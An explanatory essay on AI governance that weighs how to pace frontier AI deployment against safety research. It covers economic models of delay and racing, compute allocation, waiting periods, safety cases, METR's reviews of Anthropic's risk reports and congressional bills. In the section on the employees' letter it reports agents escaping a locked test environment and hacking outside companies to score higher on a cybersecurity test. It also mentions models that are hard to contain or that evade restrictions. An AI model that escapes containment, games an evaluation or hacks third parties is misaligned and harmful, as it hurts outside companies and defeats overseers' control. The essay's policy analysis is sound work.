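Koh and Sanguanmoo include safety research in their model by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, at a rate that may be lower when the technology is used more widely. Slower deployment then lets society learn more before it commits itself and gives researchers longer to fix the problem. Deployment and safety research happen at the same time, but the current evidence determines how far deployment can go.

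Even with the best guaranteed worst case, the outcome can be bad. The regulator has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and the limit will be wrong if those estimates are wrong. The regulator must also measure how widely the company has deployed the technology, which is harder for internal use. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor overtakes that company.

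### How long is a wait worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers an extreme case in which launching superintelligence might kill everyone or greatly lengthen everyone's life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that new medicine would raise this to 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years, so launching at once would give people more expected years than never launching, unless the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is above about 97%.

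Launching later may be better if safety research is reducing the risk, but some people will die during the delay. If people have 40 years left to live on average, roughly 2.5% die each year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5%.

Suppose the risk starts at 40% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the first year the risk falls to 36%, so the chance of success rises from 60% to 64%, a relative gain of nearly 7%. Waiting remains worthwhile for about seven years, until the risk is a little under 20%. If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, the gain would be too small to justify any delay. If it halved the risk every four months, the best wait would be less than two years because there would soon be little risk left to remove. Bostrom also finds that the best wait is longest when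 safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

These results depend heavily on the prospect of very long lives and on counting only people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, but notes his earlier finding that it can favor very long delays.

For many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes sense if researchers learn most from studying the actual system, but less so if the system is dangerous as soon as it exists or the company cannot resist using it internally. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

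### What rivals do

A company that waits may lose its market to one that does not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each one puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

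With enough competitors, companies race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose being first is worth 10 to a company, but whoever is first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. On average, the winner loses 10 and everyone else loses 20. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why companies may support rules that bind the whole industry.

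Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. This can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A company that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, though a promise it could quietly break would not have this effect.

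*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep reacting to each other instead of choosing once. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. The companies may hold back even though they care only about profit.

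Suppose two competing AI companies' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and safety research advances half as fast as AI development does in a race. Slowing down to match safety research would cut their profit growth to 10%. If racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster, both companies do better by slowing down when that risk is above 10%. The public might find a 5% annual risk intolerable, but the companies would still do better by racing.

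Two companies may fail to pace themselves even when pacing is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable, so a company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the companies give up less growth. Secrecy makes it harder because a company can build a large lead with internal models before its rival notices. The gap between internal and public models can therefore make pacing harder even if the internal models never harm anyone directly.

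### Who should give up computing power?

Companies can free up chips for safety research by serving customers a little less for a while or by taking the chips from capability research. Gan compares these options during a dangerous period that begins when AI can do the work of programmers and ends when it is better than the top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, but the real shares differ between companies and change quickly.

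The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the risk of it comes from two sources. "State risk" builds up with every month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model has repeated opportunities to do harm. "Step risk" comes from each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Slowing capability research therefore prolongs state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, apart from the extra time it gives safety researchers. In symbols,

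risk per month = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later risk. Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period to get a total hazard, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard). A total hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

In the baseline, half of safety learning comes from sources that need no dedicated computing power, such as a company studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for safety research. Doubling safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

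If the company takes chips for safety research from customers, they lose services immediately, but no new model is delayed. Taking the chips from capability research instead delays better models. Halving that research's share, for instance, would make the company finish about four months late. At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, taking chips from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking them from customers, because safety researchers also get extra time.

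But delaying the end of the dangerous period also makes customers wait longer for the chips used in capability research, which become free when the period ends and that research stops. How much this matters depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. Gan calculates that if customers can use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after the dangerous period, taking chips from customers now gives more safety for each unit of service they lose than taking them from capability research. If customers can use less than that, taking chips from capability research is better. Customers would get 95% if they could use everything except the 5% for safety, and 45% if the freed chips were unsuitable for serving them, so the two cases favor opposite choices.

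Gan then looks for the safest plan that reduces customers' services by no more than 11.5% over the 18 months, or about two months of average service, and delays no new capability by more than a year. If the company keeps the division of chips fixed throughout and takes the chips for safety research from those serving customers, safety research can have 14.8% of the chips, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

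Moving the safety work earlier reduces the probability to 51%. That plan starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and gradually returns to 5%. A simpler plan does nearly as well, at 52%. It starts with about 26% for safety research and about 24% for customers, then returns both to their original shares after about 12 of the 18 months, under the model's growth assumptions. Early safety work is better because it reduces more of the risk still to come, and customers lose less early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

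If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases the plan roughly halves the total hazard.

These figures depend on assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, either. The group judged that the probability of catastrophe would be 40% if companies had to make safety cases. Gan treated that figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match, so the fall to 51% depends on assuming that safety research works well. In the model, the danger also ends after 18 months. In a test where it continued, a plan with fixed shares left the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

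If capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, a small cut to it delays progress very little, and extra chips for safety should come from that research regardless of what customers can use later. Gan places Anthropic above that level in the first half of 2026 and concludes that the company should slow capability research before it rations customers further. But this estimate counts free users and internal work as research, so the true research share could be below 64%.

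The answer also depends on how much safety researchers can learn without dedicated chips. If they can do nine tenths of their learning without them, taking chips from customers helps little, and slowing capability research is always better. A company that learns most of what it needs by studying its products therefore has a reason to delay its next model rather than take chips from customers.

### When to run them together and when to wait

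The case for deploying AI while safety research continues is strongest for products like an AI tutor that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can withdraw it in a day, one bad lesson does limited damage, and whether pupils learn depends on how they and their teachers use it. A school system can still start with a trial in some of its classes.

Waiting makes more sense for a model that might help someone create a dangerous pathogen, especially if the company plans to publish the weights. Nobody could recall the copies, so the harm would continue long after the release. Specialists can test for this ability without releasing the model. The bottom row of the worked example shows this case, where waiting is best over the widest range of possible harm.

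The decision is hardest for products whose harm is difficult to undo but appears only with use. AI companions for children could be one. If years of talking to a chatbot changed how children form friendships, a laboratory test would not show it, and withdrawing the product would not easily undo the change. A limited release is the natural compromise, but it has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If an effect takes three years to develop, three months without complaints is almost no evidence that expanding the release is safe.

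Developers and users can make a release easier to reverse by taking precautions beforehand. A developer can keep a model on its own computers instead of publishing the weights. A hospital can keep staff trained in the old procedure so it can switch off an AI system without cancelling operations. These precautions cost money, but they make early deployment less risky and its lessons more useful.

A company has less reason to delay deployment on its own if a rival would release an equally dangerous system straight away, because the public would face much the same risk either way. The company may still help by sharing its safety research or by waiting publicly so that others can follow. But companies tend to assume too readily that a rival would go ahead regardless, when the rival may be hurrying only because of them.

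## What rules for combining deployment and safety research are proposed?

Few AI companies will slow down alone, so most recent proposals would bind all the leading ones at once. Some proposals would restrict a model's release, while others would restrict its use inside the company or its training. Since July 2026, attention has shifted towards internal use because companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. No US federal law imposes any of these rules, although the government has already forced one company to take models off the market.

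### What is in force in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, because a company can hardly ignore a request from a government that has just shown it can remove a product.

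The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check what officials test or what would make them object. Because the framework's 30 days are counted back from a model's release, a company could also use the model internally for months before the government sees it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. The employees wanted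 the means to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but the letter would not block anything by itself.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Support was therefore strong among senior researchers, but the letter does not show what most employees think.

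An accident the week before had made the request more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Claude models had also hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that Anthropic ran Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented either accident.

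Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too mild. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" and "oversight" could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or thought it was too early to slow down.

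### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further than the letter in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

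- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Testing: the government or licensed testers examine the model and can block its release or further training.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside the company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit: the company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
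- Capability thresholds: the company may not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the most novel of these rules. If each model helps to build a successor that is better at the same work, progress could keep accelerating while people have less and less time to examine each model. A wait guarantees them a minimum amount of time and reduces the chance that a model with an undiscovered fault shapes the next one.

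Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a pause would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build powerful AI safely.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. It has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards. These steps require sacrifices, but Amodei calls them experiments, so the company could reverse them.

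Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. It is still modest because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written of the value of "an extra year or two", while a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reason for the small effect is plausible whatever the exact numbers are.

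### Waiting longer, or restricting more

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests restricting more kinds of internal use. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of a model, called checkpoints. Under this rule, the developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and then do nothing with that checkpoint except test its safety until the wait was over. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the developer could not quietly substitute a different model.

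annawang would let the developer continue training during the wait, because blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover a family of models once one of them was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI system, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint, but only to respond to that emergency.

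The waits could also be much longer. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, proposes a six-month wait as a stopgap, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Waits this long would leave researchers with clearly weaker models, which removes the main reason Gould and Bostock found such a small effect.

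In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes replacing the fixed period with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research and development. The public could then see the abilities that companies were using to build their next models. Brinton accepts that this rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it is clear, leaves companies their revenue, and lets the United States keep its lead over China.

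| Proposal | What the company may not do | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | Use a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Legislators |
| annawang | Use a new checkpoint internally, except for safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Legislators set the period, and an auditor handles emergencies |
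| Westover's stopgap | Use a new model for AI research | 6 months | Legislators or regulators |
| Brinton | Use an unreleased model for internal research | Public release | The company, by choosing when to release |

### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research, which would limit the share left for everything else. For example, if a law required 50% for customers and 10% for safety (invented figures), capability research could use at most 40%. The rule would not block any particular model, and it would last as long as the law did.

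An auditor would have to count chips, which is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But the auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety research, and Anthropic's staff found it hard to label even their own work. A minimum share also does not stop growth, since a company that doubled its chips every year could double its capability research too and still comply. Westover suggests a limit that would not rise as the company grows, such as capping compute spending on AI research at zero or at 10% of compute spending at the end of 2026.

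### Limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A developer without them would have to wait until it had them, however long that took. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

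A limit needs a measure. They suggested perplexity, Pachocki's choice, which captures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. This limit is attractive because two laboratories can run the same calculation on the same text without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous.

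Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, practising on programming tasks can make a model a far better programmer without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. That would be a bad side effect if Bengio is right that such rewards can teach models to deceive.

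These objections apply to the choice of measure, not to the idea of setting limits, which Amodei's capability thresholds also do. Several tests together would be harder to game than one number, but companies would have to agree on how to combine them. Whatever the measure, someone still has to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which is the purpose of a safety case.

### Should a company have to make a safety case?

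Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about its model. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this requirement lets a harmless product through quickly and can delay a dangerous one indefinitely. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan used, requiring safety cases made catastrophe much less likely.

Westover, writing on the same group's blog, opposes relying on such rules now. In the version Westover criticises, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

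Westover first objects that deploying dangerous models is only one way an AI company can cause harm. Spies could steal a model, or the method for training it, from a company that never deployed it. A rule that acts only when a model is ready may also act too late, like a driver heading for a cliff who waits until the edge to try the brakes. And rivals will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

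Applying the rule to internal use would answer part of this objection. Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment when internal use begins, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already covers a model that only its own staff could use and how the company reviews models before internal deployment. The risk of theft would remain, because it depends on the company's security rather than on how it uses the model.

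The other objection is harder to answer. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, so they would probably not only let dangerous models through but also endorse them. With no clear standard, they might also favour some companies over others.

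METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has examined an August report by Anthropic that is close to a real safety case. The report argues that catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was unlikely as of July 2026. Its supporting claims include that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

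In METR's review of 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

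The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The finding supports Westover, because limited capability is the one part of the argument certain to weaken as models improve. Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts that METR found inadequate.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, after Anthropic had shared far more private data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A year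 earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside evaluators are valuable but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

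Supporters of safety cases can draw a different lesson from METR's reviews. The reviewers noticed the weak points and published them, so they did not give way to the pressure that worries Westover, but they had no power to block anything. A regulator with that power would face a difficult choice. METR's October findings suggest that if it had insisted on confidently ruling out misalignment, it would have had to refuse models whose risk METR considered low. If it accepted a best guess, it might keep approving models as the reason for the guess disappeared. A fixed wait avoids this choice, but once it ends, the company can use the model whether or not anyone has understood it.

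### Models that never leave the company

AI companies may soon have models that they use internally but consider too unsafe to release. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

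OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The latter point fits the summer's hacking incidents, which happened during tests. Axios's account relies on insiders, and outsiders cannot examine the models.

A rule that blocks only releases could make this worse by widening the gap between the models companies use and the models everyone else can see. Brinton estimates from METR's data that, between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. The average is 5.4 points if it includes the period when Anthropic's Fable model was off the market. Anthropic's current pause on releases could widen the gap again, because its researchers may use a new model to build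 the next one once 14 days have passed since its training.

Under Brinton's rule, a company that held back a release would also have to hold back internal research on the model. That removes the advantage of secrecy, but it gives the company a reason to release a model before it is ready. The rule also treats two dangers alike. A model that could help a stranger make a pathogen may be fairly safe with a few vetted researchers, while a model that evades its restrictions is dangerous even with those researchers. Brinton's rule makes more sense for the evasive model, provided that regulators can stop the company from releasing it early.

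### Rivals and incumbents

A common objection is that a country or company that slows down loses its lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If only the United States adopted a 60-day wait, and the wait caused the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated, American companies would lose between a third and two thirds of their lead over China.

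Westover replies that the American lead is larger than it looks, because much of China's progress comes from following American work, so slower American research would slow China too. Better security would strengthen this effect by making American work harder to steal and copy. Westover still accepts that a safety-case rule might pause American companies for too long, and a six-month lag carries the same risk. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. An international agreement would answer the objection better than any domestic rule, but it would need the means of checking compliance that the July letter asked governments to develop.

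Other critics suspect that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

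How far this criticism applies depends on the law's details. Embedded evaluators and repeated testing would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a big one's, although Amodei's rules would exempt companies well behind the frontier. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader but not a company that is catching up. Overriding state law would more clearly benefit the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei said that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed.

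### Bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make the current informal system explicit.

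The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the pacing proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, the length of the whole dangerous period in Gan's model.
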